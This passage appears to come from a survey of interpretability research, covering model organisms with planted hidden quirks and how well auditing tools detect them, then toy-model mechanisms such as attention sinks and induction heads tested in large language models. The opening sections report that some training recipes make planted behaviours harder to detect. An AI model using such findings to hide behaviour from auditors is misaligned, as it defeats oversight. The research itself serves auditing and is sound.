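A model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour. The known answer is the behaviour rather than the circuit, and the tool has to help someone who hasn't been told the behaviour find it. These models are far closer in size and ability to the models people want to audit, but the planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose naturally.

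Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how easy it can be. They studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the change that fine-tuning had made to the activations over 10,000 unrelated web texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}\big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

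Converting this difference into tokens often revealed the topic of the training data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary". Adding the difference to the activations made the model write text similar to its training data, even in response to unrelated requests. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

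Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting to training texts that all share a topic. Mixing in unrelated data removed most of the trace, but the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well.

#### The same quirk, trained in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They planted three harmless quirks in language models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

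Seven methods were used to train the quirk into a model. Three train a finished model further, one on example conversations, one on documents that embed the quirk, and one on pairs of better and worse responses. Three more do the same but add an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, repeats the model's original preference-training stage with some of the data changed to fit the quirk, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

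The suite has 61 of these models and 96 distilled variants, which learned a quirk from another model's responses. The team adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. This matters because a stronger quirk is probably easier to find. Quirks also rarely appeared where they shouldn't, in 0.14% of responses on average for the directly trained models.

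Four methods then tried to reveal the quirks:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering adds the average difference from the original model to the activations and examines the resulting text.
- The logit lens converts inner activations directly into tokens.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes between layers.

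The results for activation oracles show how much the training method matters:

| Models | Average accuracy at identifying the quirk |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| All models distilled from trained models | 16.3% |
| Distilled from models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models trained further on response pairs | 6.0% |
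| Distilled from integrated models | 4.8% |

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest score in nearly every comparison that used oracles or steering, although the logit lens did better on the integrated model for Italian food. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods varied with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Retraining the baking models with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the variation. Distilled models may be harder to interpret because they learn from a model's ordinary responses rather than from artificial texts about the quirk.

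Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Minder and colleagues found a much more reliable reduction, even with one part unrelated data to ten parts relevant. Part of that reduction may have come from a weaker planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues prevented this weakening by matching the models. The two studies also used different tools and models, so the weaker behaviour may not fully explain why their results differ.

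#### Hard to read or merely damaged?

A low score doesn't prove that a model organism is realistic. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from the same suite. Two baking models each showed the quirk 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across the 19 models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and conversation skills (0.61). Some quirks may therefore have been hard to find because training had damaged the model.

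Wang and colleagues recommend checking general ability and the naturalness of a model's outputs as well as the quirk. They prefer training on response pairs to imitating examples, and advise against adding chat data by default. They also average the weights of the trained and original models:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

A smaller $q$ keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the planted behaviour, so the researcher has to measure both.

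### What a benchmark score can establish

A tool's score on one model organism depends on the training recipe as well as the tool, so neither 41% nor 16% is the accuracy to expect on a behaviour that arose by itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and also found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. But they didn't match how strongly the models showed each behaviour, as Szablewski and colleagues point out, and this may explain some of the difference. Tool developers should report results for several recipes, including distillation, with the behaviour equally strong in each model, and give the lowest score as well as the average.

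Defenders of simple benchmarks reply that an easy test can still rule out a bad tool. Lindner and colleagues call compiled models a minimum bar, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool that can't find circuits in their small networks won't find them in the largest language models. This is a good argument if the test is easier in every respect that matters to the tool. InterpBench may not meet that condition for gradient-based tools, because its gradients are small. The condition fails more clearly for Matryoshka autoencoders, which recovered almost nothing when features were independent and equally common, yet lead on five of SAEBench's eight scores for real language models, including some that Chanin's audit doesn't call into question.

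Before rejecting a tool, a researcher should therefore check that another method can find the answer in the same model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for synthetic features with labelled probes, which scored 0.974, so the information was present and the autoencoders missed some of it. The distilled model organisms have no such control. Szablewski and colleagues gave the oracles activations from prompts that don't trigger the quirk, and a well-hidden quirk may leave little trace in those activations for any tool to find.

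## Testing the mechanism in a full-scale language model

With a compiled program or a model organism, the researcher knows what is inside the model because she put it there. With an ordinary language model, she has only a prediction from the toy model. She can test it in four steps:

1. Derive a signature from the toy model, such as the internal swap in the phone-number example.
2. Look for the signature in open models of increasing size, preferably from one family with the same training data. Small models are cheap to test but can mislead, as the 70-million-parameter Pythia would have done about induction heads and few-shot learning.
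3. Intervene on the parts that show the signature, and make the same change to randomly chosen parts of the same kind.
4. Measure how much of the behaviour the mechanism explains, on ordinary text as well as on test prompts.

The last step is to measure how well the model does when only the proposed parts work normally, and how well it does when only those parts are missing. If it does well both times, the mechanism is sufficient but other parts can replace it. If it does badly both times, the mechanism is necessary but incomplete.

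### Changing one feature at a time

When a mechanism found in a toy model doesn't appear in the language model, any difference between the two models could be responsible. Liu recommends interpolation, building a series of models between the toy and the real one and changing one feature of the network or the data at each step. If the mechanism is present at one step and gone at the next, the researcher knows which change to study.

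Liu's example is the student project on an image-generating network, a diffusion model trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. The student's toy version replaced the network and the data at the same time, and the measurement that worked in the toy version didn't carry over to the real one. Liu suggested an intermediate model:

| | Network | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Toy version | Small MLP | Points in a plane |
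| Intermediate | Realistic image network | Ten images, one per class |
| Original | Realistic image network | All of CIFAR-10 |

Only the data differ between the last two rows. If the phenomenon still appears with ten images, it doesn't depend on the variety of the photographs, and the student can start simplifying the network. Liu doesn't report how the project ended, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works. In another project, a student failed to make simple data behave like real data. The group then noticed that the real data had an adjustable setting that made them simpler. One can therefore start with simple data and make them more realistic, or start with real data and simplify them.

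Interpolation can miss features that matter only in combination. In Chan and colleagues' picture-labelling task, in-context learning needed both bursty sequences and many characters, so adding either one alone to a toy model that lacked both would have changed little.

### Attention sinks

Researchers have carried out most of these steps for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of a head's attention whatever their content. In many heads of a language model, the sink is the first token of the text, which is often only a marker for the start. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. These heads made up 46% of the total in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

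When the first token is a sink, it usually also has an unusually small value vector, which is what a head copies when it attends there. Its vector in the residual stream is usually much larger than normal, sometimes by a factor of thousands in a few dimensions.

#### The Bigram-Backcopy task

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, designed a task that reproduces all three. Each sequence begins with a start token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities taken from pairs of neighbouring letters in Shakespeare. Three characters (t, e and the space) are triggers, and the character after a trigger is a copy of the one before it, so "h e" continues with "h".

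A transformer with one attention head and one MLP learned the task almost perfectly. At a trigger, the head attended to the previous character and copied it. Everywhere else it attended to the start token, whose value was close to zero, so it added almost nothing. Removing the head ruined the copying but left the other predictions intact, while removing the MLP made the other predictions nearly random. Guo and colleagues call a head active when it contributes to the output and dormant when it doesn't. The attention weights in a standard head have to add up to 1, so a dormant head has to put its attention on a token that adds little to the output.

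#### Why the sink keeps growing

Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified network late in training, when the MLP already knows the letter pairs. At a non-trigger character $v$ with $n$ characters in the text so far, the network's scores for the next character are

$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+n}\,\beta + \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+n}\sum_k n_k\,\xi_k\,u_k$$

The vector $p_v$ contains the correct probabilities. The start token has attention score $\alpha$ and value $\beta$, and all other attention scores are zero. Character $k$ has occurred $n_k$ times, and attending to it raises the score for character $k$ (the direction $u_k$) by an amount proportional to $\xi_k$.

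The sum on the right is noise, because it favours characters that happen to have occurred already. A larger $\alpha$ shrinks it. With 100 characters, the start token gets 1% of the attention when $\alpha = 0$ and 92% when $\alpha = 7$. As the noise shrinks, so does the pressure to reduce it further:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$$

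Training ten times as long adds only about 1.15 to $\alpha$, but the growth never stops.

The more attention the start token receives, the more its value disturbs the prediction, so training shrinks $\beta$ until it affects all characters equally. A small value makes the start token a better place to attend. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement, and they predicted that it would end with the start token having nearly the same attention score from all non-trigger tokens.

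Their theorem also allows stable solutions without a strong sink, probably because it makes the simplifying assumption that the character counts $n_k$ are fixed, which lets $\beta$ cancel the noise exactly. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a similar task requires a sink. The network has to output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. If a head spread its attention over ordinary tokens when the answer was zero, it would have to turn their values into zero, and then it couldn't output their average at the trigger. A single attention layer that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore give nearly all its attention to the first token at every non-trigger position. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and position.

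Both toy models suggest that softmax, the function that makes the attention weights add up to 1, causes the sinks. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, the sinks and small values disappeared and the network still learned the task. The large residual vectors appeared only in networks with at least three layers. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent removed these large vectors but not the sinks.

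#### Tests in Llama and OLMo

Guo and colleagues then looked for heads in Llama 2 7B that are active on some texts and dormant on others. One head in layer 16 attended to the first token on Wikipedia articles but spread its attention over many tokens on computer code. Setting its output to zero raised the loss considerably on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia, as the toy model predicts. They found many heads that depend on the type of text but chose this one because the condition that activates it was easy to describe, so its behavior may be more clear-cut than that of most such heads.

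They tested the predictions about training on checkpoints of OLMo-7B:

| Prediction | Toy transformer | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The first token's value shrinks | Yes | Yes |
| Other tokens give it nearly equal attention scores | Yes | Yes |
| Its attention score grows with the logarithm of time | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Its residual vector grows linearly | Yes | Yes |

The nearly equal scores are the most persuasive match because nobody had reported them before. But these measurements come from one layer and variations on one short prompt. They also show only that the quantities change together, not that each causes the other to change.

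Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that closely resembles the toy head. The Gemma head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The apostrophe has the largest value vector, and the start token has the smallest.

#### Changing how the model trains

A stronger test is to give heads another way to switch off and see whether sinks still form. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. In some models, they added a gate that multiplies each head's output.

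| Change to the model | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Gate per head, depends on the current activations | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Gate per head, the same for every input | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |

When the gate could respond to the text, most sinks disappeared and the model predicted text equally well. The sinks remained with a fixed gate, which can't switch a head off for one passage and on for the next. This is good evidence that sinks serve the same purpose in the language model as in the toy model. There is also evidence for the role of softmax. As Guo and colleagues note, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) prevented sinks in models of up to a billion parameters by replacing softmax with a function whose weights don't have to add up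 to 1.

The extra normalisation removed most of the extreme activations but left the sinks. Language models can therefore form sinks without extreme activations, as the toy network did when trained with plain gradient descent. In standard models, the two seem to be connected. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the extreme activations appear two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. It also reports that the causal relation between them depends on the architecture.

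A trained model may depend on its attention sinks even though another model can learn to do without them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that removing sinks made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it. Barbero and colleagues trained small language models with a start token always in the first position. Leaving that token out at test time eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, although removing the token may have harmed the model in other ways.

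#### A rival explanation

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. A sink slows this blending. In Gemma 7B, changing one word in the prompt disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more when the start token was missing. If they are right, sinks should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Larger Llama 3.1 models do have more sinks. In the 120-million-parameter models the team trained, sinks were almost absent with training texts of 128 tokens and common with much longer ones.

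Sun and colleagues found a result that fits the over-mixing explanation less well. When they left the first 1,024 positions of each text out of the training loss, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%. They concluded that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. This doesn't directly contradict the other experiment, which varied the longest context rather than removing the shortest ones. The toy model forms sinks with only one layer, where repeated mixing can't occur, so over-mixing isn't necessary for sinks, though it may well strengthen them in deep models.

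The results from removing the Llama head and from the gates confirm the active-dormant mechanism. Mutual reinforcement is partly confirmed, because the predicted quantities change together in OLMo, but nobody in this work has blocked one to see whether the other stops. The optimiser's effect on extreme activations is untested here, since Sun and colleagues used a version of Adam throughout. The share of sink heads that ever become active is also unclear.

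### How models learn which words belong together

The Bigram-Backcopy theory starts late in training. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) explains the beginning, when a model first associates words such as "fish" and "pond". Its theory covers attention-only transformers that start with very small weights and train by plain gradient descent on the full dataset. Unlike most such theories, it doesn't assume that the text has an artificial structure.

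An untrained network gives every word the same probability. The first training step therefore raises the score of word $j$ after word $i$ according to how much more often $j$ follows $i$ than an even spread over the vocabulary $V$ would predict:

$$\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output weights are approximately $s\eta\bar B$. The other weights combine the table $\bar B$ with two more statistics. One measures which words, such as "she" and "they", are interchangeable because similar words come before them. The other measures which words tend to appear before others in the same text, such as "pond" before "fish".

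The weights also grow at different rates, the value weights roughly as $(s\eta)^2/2$ and the attention weights roughly as $(s\eta)^4/8$. When $s\eta = 0.1$, these multipliers are 0.005 and about 0.00001, compared with 0.1 for the weights that grow as $s\eta$, so the network learns which word follows which long before it learns where to attend.

Im and colleagues moved from the theory towards real models in two steps, much as Liu recommends. They first trained a three-layer attention-only network on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using only the 3,000 most frequent words. With a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and still above 0.7 after 100.

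By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Since $e^{-5.35} \approx 0.005$, the network typically gave the correct word a probability of about half a percent. The theory therefore describes a network that has learned some associations but is still a very poor language model.

Pythia-1.4B's weights couldn't be compared directly with the theory's predictions, because the model has MLPs and many heads per layer. Instead, the model was fed one token at a time, and the correlations between tokens in each layer were compared with those the theory predicts from web text. Agreement was very strong early in training, except for attention in the first layer. The model later drifted away from the predictions, beginning with the earlier layers. Leaving out the MLPs' contribution changed the correlations noticeably only in the first layer, which suggests that an attention-only toy model loses little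 of the mechanism.

The theory is partly confirmed for early training, but the Pythia comparison only measures similarity, without an intervention. A direct test would change how often two words occur together in the training text and check whether the model's association between them changes by the amount the theory predicts.

### A shortcut for indirect objects

A toy network can also solve the same task as the language model with a different mechanism. GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with attention heads that use the output of earlier heads. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny networks on a symbolic version of the task, in which "John Mary Mary" continues with "John" and "John Mary John" continues with "Mary".

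With one layer and one head, the network gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads in the same layer it was always right, although it had no MLPs and a width of only 8. One head mostly added the two names, and the other mostly subtracted the wrong name from the right one:

$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}$$

The heads work in parallel, so neither needs the other's output. The evidence contradicts this circuit as an account of GPT-2 small. In Trott's terms, the function is the same but the relations between the parts differ.

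Adhikari suggests that circuits in language models may be more complicated than necessary because the models must do many tasks at once. But the toy task is also much easier than the original. It has only 60 sequences, made from six names and two word orders, and every training batch contained all of them, so none were left for testing. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the network learned a rule that works for new names. The fixed positions also helped, since accuracy fell to about 70% when Adhikari trained the network without position information.

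A network with two layers of one head each learned a different solution, which passed information from the first layer to the second. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, while removing its contribution to the keys reduced accuracy by about 27%. Someone who wants a toy model of GPT-2's circuit should therefore use more than one layer, vary the sentences and names, and hold some of them out.

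### Small transformers and pretrained models on the same tasks

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared theory, small networks and language models more broadly. They took seven theories of what transformers can do, worked out which of 19 tasks each theory classes as easy and which as hard, and then ran three experiments.

- In the first, they trained four-layer transformers on each task, with inputs of 8 to 256 items and up to 65,536 training examples.
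- In the second, they trained on inputs of up to 32 items and tested on up to 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding.
- In the third, they gave five pretrained language models a description of the task and three solved examples, with inputs of up to 128 items.

A task counted as easy if at least one network or language model scored 90% or more at the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores zero. For a yes-or-no question, that requires 95% accuracy.

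The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. The bottom row gives the score for predicting that every task is hard, a baseline that isn't from the paper.

| Theory | What it assumes | Trained (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head picks one earlier position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | Shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
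| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that compare sums | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Attention can only count earlier items | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Limited messages, unlimited local computation | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Tasks are hard if small input changes often flip the answer | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Every task is hard | – | 11 | 10 | 15 |

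Sensitivity applies to only nine of the tasks, so its counts look worse than they are. C-RASP did best in all three experiments, but for the pretrained models it did worse than labeling every task hard.

A theory can also predict a result correctly but explain it wrongly. According to several theories, transformers can't represent parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. The small transformers did fail at parity, but they failed to fit even their training data when the inputs had only eight bits. Altabaa and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning the task, which only the sensitivity theory addresses.

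#### Where small and pretrained models disagree

Both kinds of model have a result for 17 tasks in the paper's summary table, and they disagree on six:

| Task | Small transformers | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two symbols is more common | Easy | Hard |
| Retrieve the item at a given position | Easy | Hard |
| Match one type of bracket, limited depth | Easy | Hard |
| Match two types of bracket, limited depth | Easy | Hard |
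| One induction step | Easy | Hard |
| Does a graph contain a given link? | Hard | Easy |

Small transformers solved six of the 17 tasks, and pretrained models solved two. Their results agreed on 11 tasks, but ten of those were tasks that neither solved. Even if their successes were unrelated, we would expect about ten agreements, so 11 is weak evidence of a relationship.

However, the comparison is uneven because the small networks trained on thousands of examples of each task, while the language models were given only three in a prompt. Altabaa and colleagues also switched reasoning off in the main experiment because the theories describe a single pass through the network. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at up to 128 items, but exceptions included bracket matching and binary addition. The bracket failures may come from the unusual answer format. Finding a link in a graph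 was the only task that just the language models solved, but small transformers could learn it when the team gave them feedback on every link instead of only the final answer.

A model that fails one of these tests may still have the mechanism. Language models have induction heads, yet none of the five models passed the induction test at 128 items. The prompt, the tokenizer or the length of the input could have caused the failures. Finding out whether the mechanism is present requires looking inside the model, which this study didn't do.

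## How often toy mechanisms have held up, and what the successes share

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often a mechanism found in a toy model also appears in full-scale language models. The cases discussed so far allow a rough tally, and adding four other well-known cases makes it less dependent on in-context learning, grokking and superposition.

### Four more cases

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue games of Othello, a board game, from lists of moves alone. Probes could still recover which player held each square from the network, and when the team edited this internal board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear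 probe is enough if it looks for the current player's discs and the opponent's, instead of black and white ones.

Language models can track a changing situation too. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) fine-tuned BART and T5 on text about small worlds, such as a row of beakers of coloured liquid. They could read each object's state from the activations, and editing that state changed the text in predictable ways. This only partly confirms the Othello claim, because these worlds are much closer to a board game than to most text.

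*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) concerns what a network must know about the process that generates its data. Suppose the process has a few hidden states. An ideal observer keeps a list $b$ of their probabilities and updates it after each token $x$:

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and emits $x$. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes the points form a fractal. A linear map from a small transformer's activations reproduced that fractal. Nobody knows the process behind natural text, so it is hard to calculate which pattern to look for in a language model, and the claim is untested.

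*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" generally couldn't answer questions that required "B is A". *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the "Reversal Curse" via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) later explained this with simplified models, including a one-layer transformer. In these models, training strengthens the weights that lead from A to B without strengthening those that lead from B to A. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also trained language models on reversed text, and the models did much better on reversed questions. This only partly confirms the explanation, because the remedy would also work under other explanations in which the direction of training matters.

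A two-hop question combines two facts, such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on synthetic facts until the models could answer such questions. Earlier layers found the linking item (Texas, in the example), and later layers used it to look up the second fact. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the same two steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the team replaced the model's features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. But the model also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the study only partly confirms the two-step mechanism.

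### The tally

The table has one row per claim. It isn't exhaustive, and it leaves out general theories of what transformers can compute, as well as small models that reproduce failures already diagnosed in large ones.

| Toy claim | Test at scale | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads copy repeated text | Removing them reduced two small language models to chance | Confirmed |
| Networks represent numbers as waves | Changing the waves in a Llama model changed its sums | Confirmed |
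| A head can switch off by attending to a sink | Most sinks disappeared when heads had a gate | Confirmed |
| Induction heads explain the lower loss late in a text | They explain the early jump, but their share at scale is unknown | Partly confirmed |
| Rare and varied items favour in-context learning | Helpful training passages had more rare tokens, but differed in other ways | Partly confirmed |
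| In-context learning fades with long training | It fades for unfamiliar tokens | Partly confirmed |
| Recall explains why convolutional models lag behind attention | Adding some attention closed most of the gap | Partly confirmed |
| Layered data produce induction heads, function vectors and self-repair | Two of the three develop similarly in OLMo-1B | Partly confirmed |
| Networks store more features than dimensions | This is clear only for tokens at the output | Partly confirmed |
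| Correlated features form clusters and circles | The shapes match, but there was no intervention | Partly confirmed |
| Superposition makes loss fall as 1/width | The exponent was 0.91 instead of 1 | Partly confirmed |
| Networks add by rotation | Models also need a separate estimate of size | Partly confirmed |
| Cross-layer transcoders skip steps | Gemma shows signs of this, but its true circuit is unknown | Partly confirmed |
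| Sinks and small values reinforce each other | They change together in OLMo-7B | Partly confirmed |
| Word statistics predict what a network learns early on | Correlations in Pythia match at first | Partly confirmed |
| A network trained on moves tracks the board | Editing tracked states changed the text of fine-tuned models | Partly confirmed |
| Learning "A is B" doesn't teach "B is A" | Training on reversed text helped | Partly confirmed |
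| Two-hop questions take two steps inside the network | Swapping the linking item changed the answer, but a shortcut exists | Partly confirmed |
| Induction heads explain few-shot learning | Function-vector heads matter more | Contradicted |
| In-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning | The two behave differently | Contradicted |
| Every feature is a single direction | Days and months form circles | Contradicted |
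| Features form regular polytopes | Related features form clusters | Contradicted |
| Two parallel heads identify indirect objects | GPT-2 small uses heads that feed one another | Contradicted |
| Attention runs gradient descent on a small internal model | Nobody has located the small model | Untested |
| Networks grok during pretraining | Nobody has shown one circuit replacing another | Untested |
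| A layer computes more functions than it has neurons | None | Untested |
| The Adam optimiser causes extreme activations | None with another type of optimiser | Untested |
| Activations trace the geometry of beliefs | The process behind natural text is unknown | Untested |

Three of the 28 claims are confirmed, 15 are partly confirmed, five are contradicted and five are untested. Of the 23 tested claims, 18 (78%) held up at least in part, but only three (13%) held up fully.

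The 78% is probably too high an estimate for toy mechanisms in general. Researchers have more reason to follow up a striking result than a dull one, and a failed search for a mechanism is harder to publish than a successful one. If all five untested claims were false, the share would fall to 64%, but even that figure covers only claims prominent enough to make the list.

The claims also aren't independent. Five are about superposition, three are about induction heads, and three are about attention sinks. Several tests used the same Pythia models, so a peculiarity of Pythia could affect many rows.

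The count also depends on how one splits results into claims. The 28 claims come from about 17 lines of work. Three of those lines are confirmed if each gets the grade of its most successful claim, but none is if all of a line's tested claims must be confirmed. The grades also depend on judgment, and a more lenient grader could call the two-hop mechanism confirmed because the swap worked as predicted.

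Some of the pattern comes from how people worded the claims. Each of the three confirmed claims was that a part or representation exists and does a particular job, which a few good interventions can establish. Four of the five contradicted claims were about every feature, the general shape of representations, or the whole of few-shot or in-context learning. One clear exception is enough to refute a claim that broad, however good the toy model was.

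### Do the proposed criteria pick out the successes?

Trott suggests two things to look for when judging, before testing, which toy mechanisms are likely to carry over. The mechanism's function should concern tokens, the units that models process, rather than abstract human concepts, so that it clearly helps to predict text. It should also be able to extend from exact matches to more abstract ones. Trott drew both ideas partly from the success of induction heads, so that success isn't independent evidence for them.

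Five criteria seem worth comparing, and each has a counterexample:

| Criterion | Case in its favour | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism helps with the real training objective | Copying helps to predict text | The two-head shortcut for indirect objects would help too |
| The toy keeps the data property that causes the behaviour | Real word statistics replaced polytopes with clusters | Sums of bare symbols still produced waves like those in language models |
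| The prediction is quantitative | The scaling exponent counted against weak superposition | The best evidence on sinks was qualitative |
| The mechanism survives changes of seed and size | Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer | Networks that learned modular addition varied a lot, but the waves carried over |
| The omitted parts don't offer an easier solution | Function-vector heads took over few-shot learning | Leaving out the MLPs didn't stop induction heads from carrying over |

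A language model will probably learn a task that helps with its training objective, but this doesn't determine which mechanism it will use. Finding the right name helped both GPT-2 small and Adhikari's tiny network in training, but they do it with different circuits.

Quantitative predictions are easier to refute, so a match is stronger evidence, but there is no sign in the table that they succeed more often. Guo and colleagues made both kinds of prediction from their account of attention sinks. Their qualitative prediction, that a head would matter on some types of text and not on others, held up well. In OLMo-7B, the evidence was inconclusive for their quantitative prediction that attention scores would grow logarithmically.

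Stability across seeds can be a misleading sign of whether a toy mechanism will hold up in real models. Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks had circular embeddings by their strict test, yet language models represent numbers with waves. The polytopes of the superposition model reappeared across a range of sparsities, but features occurred independently in all those runs, and the shapes did not persist once the data had the correlations of real text.

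The criteria about data and omitted parts fit the failures best. Polytopes and single directions appeared in models trained on data in which every feature was independent and needed only one number. Support for the analogy with fine-tuning came from networks trained directly on regression, unlike language models. The two-head shortcut relied on an easy task with 60 sequences. In few-shot learning, larger models had an alternative mechanism that was weak in the smallest model.

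These explanations are easy to give in hindsight, but before the test nobody had a list of the data properties that mattered. A researcher can make the two criteria more useful by applying them inside the toy setting. This means restoring the omitted parts one at a time, replacing the random data with data that has the statistics of real text, and checking whether the mechanism survives. Prieto and colleagues needed only a small network to show that the polytopes depended on the data.

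The table couldn't establish any of the criteria statistically. Suppose exactly three of the eight confirmed or contradicted claims met some criterion. The probability that they would be the three confirmed ones by chance is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{8}{3}} = \frac{1}{56} \approx 1.8\%$$

None of the five criteria separates the groups perfectly. The probability that at least one would do so by luck could be as high as 9%. That figure doesn't account for the freedom to decide, after seeing the results, whether a case meets a criterion.

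### How a false model can explain something

Philosophers of science have debated a more general version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes toy models as extremely simplified and strongly distorted, including only a few of the causes at work in the real system. They usually predict badly, so it isn't obvious why studying one should explain anything about the world.

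Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) distinguish two kinds of toy model in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*. One kind, the embedded toy model, belongs to a well-confirmed theory. Their example is a solar system with only the Sun and one planet. This model is false, but we can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets back and calculate how much they change the orbit. An embedded toy model can show how the phenomenon actually comes about.

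An autonomous toy model has no theory of this kind behind it. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two groups live on a grid, and people move if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours belong to their own group. Segregated neighbourhoods form even though nobody demands one. The model ignores income and education, and we have no general theory to predict the effect of adding them. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that some models like this one show only how a phenomenon could arise. They consider such models valuable too, because they can suggest hypotheses and help in teaching.

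Most toy models of language models look autonomous by this standard, though particular omissions are exceptions. Elhage and colleagues could drop the biases from their transformers because they knew exactly how to represent them in another way. Nobody knows how to account for the missing MLPs as precisely. A circuit in an attention-only network therefore shows how a language model could copy text, and researchers had to intervene in language models to show that they do copy it that way.

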